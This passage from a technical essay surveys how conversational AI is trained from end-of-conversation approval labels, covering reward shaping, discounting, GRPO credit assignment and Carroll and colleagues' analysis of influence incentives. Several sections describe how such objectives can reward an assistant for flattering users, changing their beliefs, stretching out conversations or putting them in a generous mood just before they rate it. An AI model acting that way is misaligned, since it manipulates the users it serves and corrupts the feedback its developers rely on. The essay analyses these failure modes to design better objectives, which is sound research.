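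No human judged the conversations, and the same model produced the training pairs and the verdicts. The test also picks the reply that looks best immediately. It would reward a clarifying question only if the unfinished conversation already scored well, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict a real user's final label.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *INTERMT*, collected human judgements of both individual turns and whole conversations. Language models and image tools generated the dataset's 52,600 conversations, which contain text and images, from 15,604 opening questions. Thirty paid annotators rated turns on four criteria and conversations on five, producing 32,459 sets of preference annotations. Agreement between people was 83% to 86% on the turn criteria and 81% to 84% on the conversation criteria.

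Chen and colleagues used these data to train judge models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on either prefix preferences, which compare two replies to the same history, or chain preferences, which compare two complete conversations that share only the opening question. Modelling prefix preferences captured human judgements better. However, models trained on chain preferences transferred to single turns more easily than models trained on prefix preferences transferred to whole conversations. Chen and colleagues attribute this to people's overall preferences being more stable than their reactions to a particular turn.

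The advantage of prefix preferences isn't surprising, since two replies to the same history differ in fewer ways than two conversations do. But a preference that is easier to predict isn't necessarily a better reward. In the laptop example, the preference between the question and immediate advice may be quite predictable and still favour the worse opening. The annotators also read generated conversations, so their verdicts are not approval labels from users.

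Chen and colleagues also asked five commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose between pairs, with and without written reasons. All ten versions matched the human choice only 50% to 55% of the time on average, and guessing would give 50%. Later models may do better, but the result is a reason to check a model judge against human choices before using it in place of final labels.

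### Turn scores inside a sigmoid

The simplest way to connect turns to an approval label is to give each turn a score and add the scores up before converting the total into a probability. Chatterji and colleagues analyse this logistic model, using it to prove that a system can learn from one label per episode. If gₜ is the score of turn t, then

P(y = 1 | τ) = σ( g₁ + g₂ + … + g_H )

A total of 0 gives a 50% chance of approval. A positive total gives a higher chance, and a negative total gives a lower one.

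Reply scores add up, but how much a reply changes the probability of approval depends on the total so far. A reply worth +2 raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.88 if the total is 0, but only from 0.88 to 0.98 if the total is already +2.

This can change which reply is best. Suppose the assistant has one turn left and can give either a safe reply that scores 0 or a risky one that scores +2 or −2 with equal probability. In the laptop conversation, the safe reply might repeat standard advice, while the risky one might suggest an unusual fix that may annoy the user if it fails.

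| Score so far | Approval with the safe reply | Approval with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | σ(−2) = 0.12 | ½ · σ(0) + ½ · σ(−4) = 0.26 |
| +2 | σ(2) = 0.88 | ½ · σ(4) + ½ · σ(0) = 0.74 |

Both options have an expected score of 0, so they are equally good for a policy that maximises the sum of the scores. A policy that maximises approval should gamble when the conversation has gone badly and play safe when it has gone well. If the user is already likely to disapprove, a further mistake does little to reduce the chance of approval.

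The assistant's state therefore needs to include the score so far. Suppose the score before the last turn is −2 or +2 equally often. If the assistant's summary of the conversation omits this score, the assistant has to treat both cases alike, and either option gives an average approval of 0.50. If the summary includes it, the assistant can choose the better option each time and reach 0.57. Chatterji and colleagues note more generally that, because of the sigmoid, the best policy may need more than the current state even when the total score is the sum of the turn scores. Using the full history as the state removes this problem.

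We would need data to know whether real users behave like this. The laptop table is additive in probability, since a thorough answer adds 0.2 after either opening. A logistic model that matches the other three paths exactly would predict 0.78 for CT instead of 0.80. The difference is small because the sigmoid is almost straight in the middle, but it would be larger for conversations that users nearly always approve or nearly always reject. The model can also give late turns more weight, but if each score depends only on its own turn, it can't represent interactions between turns, such as a question that is valuable only when a good answer follows.

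### Paying for predicted approval

A terminal reward gives the model no reward until the conversation ends, so a developer might use the reward model to estimate the chance of approval after every turn. Using that estimate as a reward after each turn changes the objective. Let pₜ be the predicted chance of approval after turn t, and let p₀ = 0.55 be the prediction before the first reply.

| Conversation | Predictions after each turn | Sum of the predictions | Sum of the changes |
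|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem in two turns | 0.6, 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| Drags on for five turns | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.05 |

Paying the predictions gives the slow conversation twice the reward of the good one, because every extra turn earns another 0.6. If the developer instead pays the change in the prediction, all the intermediate values cancel:

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_H − p_(H−1)) = p_H − p₀

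This is a telescoping sum. The user's opening message fixes p₀ before the assistant acts, so the policy that maximises this total also maximises the final prediction. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) proves the same property for its turn rewards, which measure how much each turn increases the support for the outcome the model eventually reaches.

A developer who wants to keep the users' labels as the target can add the changes to the ordinary reward. In potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, the reward at each turn becomes

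rₜ + γ · Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. For a conversation that ends, the potential after the end has to be 0. With γ = 1, the total is then y − Φ(s₁), however inaccurate Φ is as a prediction. If the potential at the end is not 0, the total includes it as well, and the model is also trying to impress the predictor.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, compared the two reward schemes in conversations between a teacher model and a simulated student. They based the reward on a classifier that predicted the student's preferred way of learning, and added it to a reward for the conversation as a whole. The teacher learned to prolong conversations when they rewarded the classifier's accuracy at every turn, but not when they rewarded the change in the logarithm of that accuracy. Gemini 1.5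 Pro rated the second teacher's conversations higher in quality in 81% of comparisons.

Part of that margin may come from the logarithm, since rewarding changes in accuracy without it beat rewarding accuracy itself in only 54.5% of comparisons. The reward in this experiment was also a guess about the student rather than predicted approval. But in both cases, the incentive to prolong a conversation comes from a positive reward for every turn.

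Wan and colleagues expect their extra reward to leave the best policy unchanged, citing the shaping theorem. In a conversation that ends, this holds only if training also subtracts the final potential. Otherwise, the changes in potential add up to a bonus for making the student easy to classify.

### Discounting and length

With a discount factor γ below 1, a label y given after H turns has the value γ^(H−1) · y at the first turn. With γ = 0.95 per turn, a thumbs-up counts for 0.95 after two turns and 0.63 after ten. A two-turn conversation with a 70% chance of approval is then worth 0.67, while a ten-turn conversation with a 95% chance is worth 0.60. The discounted objective therefore gives a higher value to the shorter conversation, even though fewer users approve of it and the developer asked for as much approval as possible.

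Discounting also makes the choice of numbers for the labels matter. Without it, coding disapproval as −1 instead of 0 doesn't change which policy is best. With γ = 0.95, a thumbs-down coded as −1 is discounted to −0.95 after two turns and −0.63 after ten, so the assistant can reduce the penalty by prolonging a conversation that is likely to end in disapproval. Coding disapproval as 0 removes this incentive.

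The changes in predicted approval must use the same discount factor as the return, or they no longer cancel. Suppose the first reply raises the prediction by 0.3 and the second lowers it by 0.3. If a developer uses the plain differences as rewards and discounts the second by 0.9, the total is 0.3 − 0.27 = +0.03. The assistant then gets a small reward for raising the user's expectations and disappointing them. Multiplying Φ(sₜ₊₁) by γ prevents this.

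A discount factor can also set how strong a training signal each turn gets. *UserRL* (2025), which trains models in simulated interactions with users, compares giving every turn the same signal with giving each turn the discounted sum of the rewards still to come. If the only reward is the final label, the second method gives earlier turns a weaker signal.

Developers who want short conversations can penalize each turn directly. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains models to ask useful questions, describes a reward for a whole conversation that equals the quality of the final answer minus λ times the number of turns. With λ = 0.05, another question is worthwhile only if it is expected to improve the answer's score by more than 0.05. The telephone system for Cambridge restaurants lost one point per turn and earned 20 for success, so an extra turn was worthwhile only if it raised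 the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Unlike discounting, a fixed penalty per turn lowers the reward by the same amount whether or not the user approves in the end.

When each turn has its own reward, another option is to average the rewards instead of adding them. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026), which trains simulated users, represents each dialogue by the mean of its turn rewards. A dialogue then doesn't score higher just for having more turns, but adding a useful turn can lower its score. For example, if two turns score 1 each, adding a third that scores 0.7 lowers the mean from 1 to 0.9, although the sum rises from 2 to 2.7. If there is only one reward for the whole dialogue, the method copies it to every turn, so the mean equals that reward regardless of length.

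## Judging the whole conversation by the user's final view

A label given at the end of a conversation records the user's opinion at that point, which the assistant may have changed along the way. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user called Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant that learns to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than holding her to the plan. Alice ends up eating fast food with a clear conscience and is truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the plan.

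### A reward function for every state of mind

An ordinary MDP has one reward function. The dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) that Carroll and colleagues introduce has one for each cognitive state a person could reach. The cognitive state, θ, is everything in a person that affects how they evaluate the conversation, including preferences, beliefs and mood. If θ₀ is the user's cognitive state before the first reply and θₜ is the one after turn t, a single rule describes how the conversation and the person change together:

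P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ | sₜ, θₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The reward R(s, a; θ) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to reply a in state s. The person may have been in a different cognitive state when they received the reply. For example, a student who was annoyed by a hint may later think highly of it. The same turn therefore has several possible scores, and an objective has to specify which one counts. The table shows four of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, with sums over turns 1 to H.

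| Objective | What the policy maximises | Training that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ_H) | One label from the user after the last turn |
| Real-time reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ₋₁) | Thumbs on each reply as it arrives, added up |
| Initial reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀) | A model of what the user wanted at the start, applied to long simulated conversations |
| Myopic reward | R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ₋₁), next reply only | Standard RLHF with turns as steps |

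Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a policy with a system that never acts. The policy influences a person if it changes how likely their cognitive state is to develop in different ways. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

This definition is broad. A tutor who teaches anything influences the student, and accidental side effects count too, so an influence incentive is not always bad. It is also hard to say what an inactive chatbot would be, since a user without an assistant might search the web or ask a friend. Carroll and colleagues accept that the comparison is hard to define in practice.

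### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores depend on which state he is in:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
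| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the interaction lasts one turn. If the system does nothing, natural Bob gives it 10. If it shows him conspiracy theories, influenced Bob gives it 100. Natural Bob would have given that −100, but final reward counts only the rating Bob gives at the end. Influencing Bob is therefore the best policy under final reward, even in a single turn.

In longer interactions, the last turn determines which version of Bob judges the conversation, and that version scores every turn. The system can get 10 per turn by never influencing him or 100 per turn by always influencing him. Any mixture scores worse than one of these two strategies.

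| Objective | One turn: nothing / conspiracies | Three turns: nothing / conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | 10 / 100 | 30 / 300 |
| Real-time reward | 10 / −100 | 30 / 100 |
| Initial reward | 10 / −100 | 30 / −300 |
| Myopic reward | 10 / −100 | 10 / −100 at each turn |

Real-time reward at least includes natural Bob's objection, so influence has to make up for a loss of 100 before it can beat inaction. After two turns, the totals are 20 for inaction and 0 for influence, and influence has the higher total only from the third turn on.

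Under initial or myopic reward, the system doesn't influence Bob, but only because he starts out in his natural state. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep feeding him conspiracy theories under either reward. Under initial reward, it would even convert him back if he changed his mind, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in.

Optimizing for initial reward can also change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. Under initial reward, the best policy pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. Under final reward, the best policy encourages him at every step except the last. Presumably he then gives up poetry, regains his old ambition, and is glad to have been a poet.

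Final reward can thus make influence just before the verdict especially valuable. In another of their examples, a person in state A scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the same person in state B scores them at 25 and 20, so the person prefers inaction in both states. Influence moves the person to state B, and inaction moves them back to state A.

Carroll and colleagues use this example against real-time reward, but final reward does no better. Over five turns, constant inaction scores 5 × 5 = 25. Under final reward, the best policy does nothing for four turns and then influences the person on the fifth, for a total of 4 × 25 + 20 = 120. The equivalent in a chat would be putting the user in a generous mood right before asking for a rating.

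The calculation assumes that a 25 from state B is worth five times as much as a 5 from state A, which many philosophers and economists would dispute. A developer who averages approval labels makes a similar comparison, because a thumbs-up counts as 1 whatever mood the user is in.

### How approval labels lead to final reward

To connect approval labels to this objective, Carroll and colleagues assume that every conversation has H turns. Every label then comes from a user in cognitive state θ_H, so a reward model that fits the labels learns to score conversations from the point of view of a user in that state. Training a policy to maximise these scores is similar to training it on the final-reward objective. The two match only approximately, partly because one label can reflect at most the total reward over all turns, but that total is enough to rank policies.

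The argument depends on several assumptions, and real conversations violate all of them to some degree.

If conversations differ in length, users give their labels at different stages, and the assistant may influence when that happens. For example, a user's enthusiasm for a business idea might peak at turn 3 and turn to doubt by turn 6. An assistant that ends the conversation after turn 3 gets its label while the user is still enthusiastic, so it can get a better label without changing the user's mind.

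The reward model has to infer the user's cognitive state from the conversation. Otherwise it blends the judgements of people in different cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues compare this blend to what they call a privileged reward, a single fixed reward function that judges everything. The blend might not match any real person's views, and they still expect it to encourage undesirable influence unless it happens to strike the right balance.

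When the labels come from users, a transcript's average approval is still an average of verdicts given at the end of the conversation, so it remains largely tied to final reward. If flattery makes users more likely to approve, flattering transcripts will have higher average approval, even if nobody can infer what a particular user was thinking. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about hired annotators, noting that a policy can learn what they reward on average without observing their cognitive states.

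**Shared dynamics.** Two people in the same cognitive state, at the same point in the same conversation, should be equally likely to react to a reply in any given way. Otherwise, a joke may relax one user and offend another, and nothing beforehand distinguishes the two. The policy then learns what gets the most approval across the group. A policy that 90% of users approve of scores higher than one that 85% approve of, even if it badly misleads the remaining 10%.

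Training has to cover the full range of situations and cognitive states in which users begin, and the reward model has to be accurate for all of them. If nearly all the labels come from confident adults, they provide little information about how an anxious teenager's views would change. The assistant's behaviour with the teenager then depends on how it generalises, and we can no longer predict it from the final-reward objective.

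Carroll and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that their idealised version if anything favours current methods, because without its assumptions the balance between different views becomes arbitrary.

### The argument for an influence incentive

The argument that final labels create an influence incentive has four premises:

1. The label comes after the last turn.
2. The person who gives it judges by the standards and beliefs they hold at that point.
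3. The conversation can change those standards and beliefs.
4. Training maximises the expected label.

The first premise is true by definition, but the person who gives the label isn't necessarily the user. When a contractor reads the transcript later, the reward depends on the contractor's cognitive state, so the model's direct incentive is to influence the contractor, as Carroll and colleagues note. Changing the user raises the reward only if it makes the transcript look better. A contractor may notice flattery that worked on the user, but may also take the user's grateful goodbye as a sign of good advice.

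One objection to the second premise is that users may judge the conversation by the aim they started with. Someone who wanted a faster laptop can ask whether it is faster, however pleasant the conversation was. Their standard stays the same, but their beliefs can still change. An assistant could convince them that the laptop will speed up in a few days and get a thumbs-up without fixing anything. A stable standard prevents this only if the user can check the result before giving the label.

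A developer can also ask users about their original aim, as the Cambridge telephone system did when it asked whether they had found the information they were looking for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores a more general version of this idea, in which developers deliberately influence people to judge by the standard that the training method assumes. That standard might be the total reward in a stretch of behaviour, or it might be regret, which is roughly how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

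The question can also affect the answer in unintended ways. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment when they read about survival rates but not when they read about the equivalent mortality rates. A user may therefore not have a settled final view until someone asks for it.

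The third premise is plausible, since almost any informative conversation changes someone's beliefs. But the conclusion requires a stronger premise, that some policy that changes the user gets more approval than every policy that doesn't. Suppose Bob gives a thumbs-up whenever his total score is above 0. Natural Bob approves of being left alone and influenced Bob approves of the conspiracy theories, so both policies get y = 1 every time and the incentive to influence him disappears.

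Approval labels probably reward influencing the user's view most when honest help would leave the user dissatisfied. Suppose users complain about a slow laptop that is just too old. In this invented example, 40% approve when the assistant tells them so, and 60% approve when it persuades them that all laptops are this slow, so the label favours persuasion.

Influence also has to work often enough to score better than inaction. In the original example, it always succeeds. Suppose instead that, in Bob's one-turn example with the original scores, the conspiracy theories convert him with probability q and otherwise leave natural Bob to score them at −100. The expected score is 100q − 100(1 − q) = 200q − 100, which exceeds the 10 points for inaction only if q is above 0.55.

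The fourth premise describes an ideal that real training doesn't reach. RLHF usually penalizes drift from the starting model, and training can only reinforce replies that the model has tried. A manipulative strategy that takes five turns in a particular order is much less likely to come up by chance than a flattering sentence. Weak optimization therefore protects more against elaborate influence than against flattery.

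The forum post *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and that a trained model will not come to value reward for its own sake. This is a reason not to assume that an assistant trained on approval labels wants approval. But if flattering replies get more thumbs-up, training can still make them more common. An influence incentive concerns which policies score best, so it can exist even if the model doesn't want approval.

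### When the later view is better informed

Judging a conversation by the user's final view is attractive because people often know more at the end of a conversation than at the beginning. Suppose a student believes that a fair coin is more likely to land on tails after five heads in a row, and she asks an assistant to polish a homework answer that says so. The assistant can polish the answer, or it can have her list every sequence of six flips that begins with five heads. There are only two, one ending in heads and one in tails, and they are equally likely.

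The student might resent the challenge at first and later be glad of it. If her scores match Bob's, she gives polishing 10 and the challenge −100 before she understands, then polishing −100 and the challenge 100 afterwards. Final reward therefore favours teaching her, while initial and myopic reward favour polishing, which leaves her mistake in place.

The user's later view is more reliable because she has seen a reason that she can check for herself. But the table doesn't show this, because its numbers would be the same if the assistant had talked her into a different mistake and she were equally pleased.

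Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can urge her to work out. She doesn't want it to while she is tired, but she is glad of the push once she has energy. Her example has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories. An objective that uses only this structure therefore can't treat the two cases differently. Even Diana's case is debatable, because she may have a right to be left alone.

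Final reward also performs well in one case where several alternatives fail. In Carroll and colleagues' model of a news feed, clickbait attracts readers at first but leaves them disillusioned. A feed optimized for initial or myopic reward shows clickbait to a reader who isn't yet disillusioned. A feed optimized for final reward shows real news instead, because a disillusioned reader would look back on the clickbait with contempt. Carroll and colleagues warn that final reward gives "carte blanche" to influence, but in this case it discourages a kind of influence that people come to regret.

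The same issue arises in the philosophical debate about nudges, small interventions that steer people's choices. Carroll and colleagues report that Paul and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew replies that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggests requiring that people endorse the nudge both before and after it.

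The coin lesson may pass that test even though the student rejects it beforehand. Pettigrew distinguishes what a person values at the moment from an overall view that also gives weight to what they value at other times. The student may dislike this challenge and still want people to correct her when she is wrong. If so, she can endorse the lesson in advance.

Even the end of the conversation may be too early to ask for a label. According to *RLHS* (2025), feedback given right after an interaction depends on what the user expects to happen, and the AI may have distorted those expectations. The paper proposes showing evaluators the consequences first, using simulated outcomes during training, and argues theoretically that this hindsight generally reduces misalignment. The student could then give her label after the teacher has marked the homework. Hindsight works well against false expectations,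 but it doesn't resolve Bob's case, since he might still be a contented conspiracy theorist a year later.

### Why adding θ to the state doesn't settle the question

Adding the user's cognitive state to the state does not avoid the problem. It does give a single reward function again, which depends on the conversation and on what the user thinks. In Bob's case, the state would record that his cognitive state was natural before the first turn and influenced after it, but the developer would still have to decide whether showing him conspiracy theories at that turn earns −100 or 100.

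Carroll and colleagues describe two ways to read this proposal. If the reward at each turn uses the user's cognitive state at that turn, the developer has chosen real-time reward, with all its problems. If the proposal leaves open which state to use, the original question remains. Information about θ could even make influence easier, because the policy could adapt its replies to the user's current beliefs.

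Including the whole history in the state can turn any of these objectives into a terminal reward, so it doesn't help choose between them.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have a true reward function behind their changing opinions, or that anyone could find it if they did. To find it, developers would have to correct for every bias in people's feedback, or else get feedback from people who were fully informed, calm and impartial.

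### Shorter and longer horizons

Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon, the number of turns over which training adds up reward, can affect an assistant's influence on someone in several ways. Shorter conversations may therefore not be safer, even if they give the assistant less time to influence that person.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because training on three-turn conversations can't produce a strategy that takes five turns. It also gives influence more time to increase the reward, as with real-time reward in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for real-time reward in processes with two cognitive states, no randomness and permanent influence. If the average reward after influence is higher than any policy could achieve without it, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

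But a longer horizon can reveal the harm done by influencing users. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click may recommend clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer period takes the resulting loss of trust into account. Carroll and colleagues cite this as one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

The effects can also combine. In one of their constructed examples, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then brings a reward of 9 that falls by 1 each step and eventually turns negative, while inaction earns 1 point per step. Over a horizon of five steps, influence totals 4 points and inaction 5. Influence has the higher total for horizons of six to fifteen steps, but at sixteen it falls behind again, 15 to 16.

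A short training horizon gives less protection against a model learning to influence users when the reward depends only on the user's final approval. Objections the user held earlier in the conversation don't lower the reward, so the model can be rewarded for changing the user's views if it does so before the label is given. Harms that appear only after the label don't lower the reward either.

Training an assistant to choose each reply separately can still optimize it for the final label over the whole conversation. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the final label from the conversation so far and a candidate reply. The assistant always gives the reply with the highest prediction, and the developer collects new labels, updates the predictor and repeats. Carroll and colleagues show for recommender systems that this amounts to repeated policy improvement. If the predictions are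 accurate enough, it leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole interaction. In practice, noisy predictions and changing users may prevent this.

### Policies that every view accepts

Some objectives use a point of view that the system hasn't influenced. Carroll and colleagues consider judging each turn by the cognitive states that the person would have had without the system. This objective still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have stayed ambitious. They also consider maximising real-time reward only among policies that leave the person's natural development unchanged. This restriction protects Bob, but it would also rule out the coin lesson, which is meant to change what the student believes.

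Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence as long as no version of the person objects. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires the following for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach:

expected Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) with the policy ≥ expected Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) with the inactive system

ParetoUD chooses a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass. This means that no other passing policy would be better from one point of view without being worse from another.

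For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor undecided. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor thinks remaining undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career. It doesn't determine which one, and it doesn't require comparing the cook's satisfaction with the teacher's.

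Natural Bob rejects any policy that shows him conspiracy theories, so only inaction passes. Diana and the student have the same numbers as Bob, so the trainer must never urge Diana to work out, and the student must keep her mistaken belief about coins. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that ParetoUD is often too restrictive. It may also be hard to optimise, and it requires knowing how the person would judge the policy from every cognitive state they could reach. Final labels show only how users judge a conversation from the cognitive state it left them in. To apply even a rough version of ParetoUD, a developer would also need to know how users would have judged the same conversation before it began.

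Each of the eight objectives fails in at least one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, either by encouraging undesirable influence or by being too cautious. The examples are small and invented, and the researchers themselves judged which behaviour was acceptable. The examples don't show how often each objective would fail in real conversations.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging how people's preferences change over time, instead of looking for the one point of view that should count. They want AI systems to influence people only in ways that keep people's values coherent and well grounded in knowledge, that people endorse on reflection, and that stay within limits on manipulation. These conditions could distinguish the coin lesson from Bob's conversion, but someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation or sufficient reflection.

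They also describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values. Diana can want to stay on the couch and still think of herself as someone who exercises. She may therefore end a conversation with several conflicting views, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which one she used.

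## How one label reaches earlier turns

Training has to use one thumbs-up at the end of a conversation to adjust how the model replies in earlier turns. The simplest method gives every reply in the conversation the same credit.

### The gradient of expected approval

Let w stand for the model's adjustable parameters. The gradient ∇ of a quantity is the direction in which a small change to w raises it fastest. Training moves w in small steps along the gradient of expected approval, E[y] = Σ P(τ) · ρ(τ). The chance ρ(τ) that users approve of a given transcript doesn't depend on w, so only P(τ) changes. Since ∇P(τ) = P(τ) · ∇log P(τ),

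∇E[y] = Σ P(τ) · ρ(τ) · ∇log P(τ) = E[ y · ∇log P(τ) ]

P(τ) is a product of the model's probabilities and the user's, and the logarithm turns it into a sum. The user's terms don't contain w, so their gradients are zero. One term per reply remains:

∇E[y] = E[ y · ( ∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_H | s_H) ) ]

This is the REINFORCE rule, which dates from 1992. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gives the same formula with a total score in place of y. A developer can estimate the gradient by averaging over collected conversations and their labels, without a model of how users respond.

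Developers usually subtract a baseline b from the label. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π(a | s) over the model's own replies is zero, and the subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

∇E[y] = E[ (y − b) · ( ∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_H | s_H) ) ]

Without discounting, the same number y − b multiplies every turn's term. In the laptop example, the baseline is the average approval, 0.55, so every reply gets a credit of +0.45 after a thumbs-up and −0.55 after a thumbs-down. Without a baseline, the credits would be 1 and 0. The expected gradient would be the same, but the variance of the update for turn 1 would be more than twice as large.

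Equal credit is correct on average. Across all conversations in which the model gave reply a in state s, the average label is Q(s, a), because differences in the later replies and the user's reactions average out. The baseline b can depend on the state, but not on the reply. If b = V(s), the average credit for a reply is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is its advantage.

### One conversation and a thousand

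Suppose a user approves of an AT conversation, in which the assistant answered at once and then gave a thorough answer. Both replies get +0.45, although the immediate answer has a true advantage of −0.15. The values from the example show where the 0.45 comes from:

| Step | Chance of approval | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers immediately | 0.55 → 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Assistant answers thoroughly | 0.40 → 0.50 | +0.10 |
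| This user approves | 0.50 → 1 | +0.50 |

Most of the credit is due to luck, since only half the users approve after such a conversation. The update still makes both replies more likely, including the one that lowered the chance of approval.

Over 1,000 conversations under the starting policy, the errors cancel:

| Turn 1 | Approved (+0.45 each) | Disapproved (−0.55 each) | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
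| Clarifying question | 350 | 150 | +0.15 |
| Immediate answer | 200 | 300 | −0.15 |

The 200 approved conversations with an immediate answer push turn 1 in the wrong direction, but the 300 disapproved ones outweigh them. The averages match the true advantages, though in practice they would match only approximately because the counts vary by chance.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose a developer compares two replies by collecting n conversations with each, and the true approval rates are p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the observed difference, which is the typical size of its random error, is

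√( [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / n )

If the true difference d is to be two standard errors, then

n = 4 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / d²

The clarifying question and the immediate answer have approval rates of 0.7 and 0.4, so d = 0.3 and n = 20. If the approval rates of two replies differ by only 0.03 around the same average, n is about 2,200, so a difference one tenth the size needs about a hundred times as many conversations.

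At these sample sizes, the observed difference has the wrong sign about 2% of the time and reaches two standard errors in only half of all attempts. A developer who wants an 80% chance of reaching two standard errors needs roughly twice as many conversations.

The counts are per option, so an effect of 0.03 requires about 4,400 labels in total. If one user in ten leaves a label, collecting them takes about 44,000 finished conversations. Rarely used replies take even longer, since an assistant that asks a clarifying question in 1% of its conversations produces only 20 examples in 2,000 conversations.

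However, one set of labels can be used for several turns at once. In the 1,000 conversations above, thorough answers also lead to approval 65% of the time and brief ones 45%. Detecting that difference takes about 48 conversations per option.

Individual replies usually matter less in longer conversations. The variance of a 0-or-1 label is at most 0.25, however long the conversation is, and the expected squares of the advantages, summed over all turns, can't exceed that variance. In a 25-turn conversation, the root-mean-square advantage is therefore at most 0.1, and it will be smaller if the user's messages and mood account for part of the variance.

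These calculations also assume that some conversations are approved. Suppose users approve only if the assistant makes the right choice between two options at each of ten turns. An assistant that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 conversations, and until then it receives only thumbs-downs. Efroni and colleagues warn that when exploration is this hard, the number of samples REINFORCE needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. They conjecture that a bonus for exploring would solve the problem. A language model that already holds sensible conversations starts out much better than random, but the warning still applies to strategies it almost never tries.

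### Comparing conversations within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The model produces a group of G responses to one prompt, each response i gets a score Rᵢ, and, in the version that Wei and colleagues describe, its credit is

(Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

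When GRPO treats a whole conversation as one response and the approval label is its score, every token the model wrote in that conversation gets the same credit. GRPO changes only the baseline and scale of that credit, so it doesn't solve the credit assignment problem.

The scale depends on how many conversations in the group succeed. In a group of eight:

| Approved | Credit for an approved conversation | Credit for a disapproved one |
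|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The model learns nothing from a group in which every conversation gets the same label. The share of such groups rises from about 1% at an approval rate of 55% to about two thirds at 95%.

GRPO also averages each response's update over its tokens. Training on a disapproved conversation lowers the probability of its tokens, but each token in a 2,000-token conversation gets a tenth of the weight it would get in a 200-token one. If long and short conversations fail equally often, the long failures therefore discourage their individual replies less.

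A model can attempt a maths problem eight times to produce a group of attempts, but a user with a slow laptop will not have the same conversation eight times. A developer could group conversations from different users who opened with similar messages, but differences between the users would add to the noise. Simulated users avoid both problems if the simulation is good enough.

Even with simulated users, the conversations in a group share only their beginning. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main objection to comparing replies turn by turn, because conversations typically diverge after the first reply and later replies respond to different histories. A developer could restore the comparison by sampling G replies at every turn and continuing from each, but the version Wei and colleagues tested needs G^(K−1) conversations for K turns. With eight replies per turn and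 five turns, that is 4,096 conversations for a single opening message.

Zhang and colleagues compared GRPO, using one score per dialogue, with their own method, which uses scores for individual turns. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models to give emotional support in 727 scenarios. A larger Qwen3 model simulated the users and judged the replies. The table shows the results on EMPA, a benchmark for emotional support conversations, averaged over three training runs.

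| Model size | Before training | GRPO, one score per dialogue | MICA, turn-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| 14 billion | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| 32 billion | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

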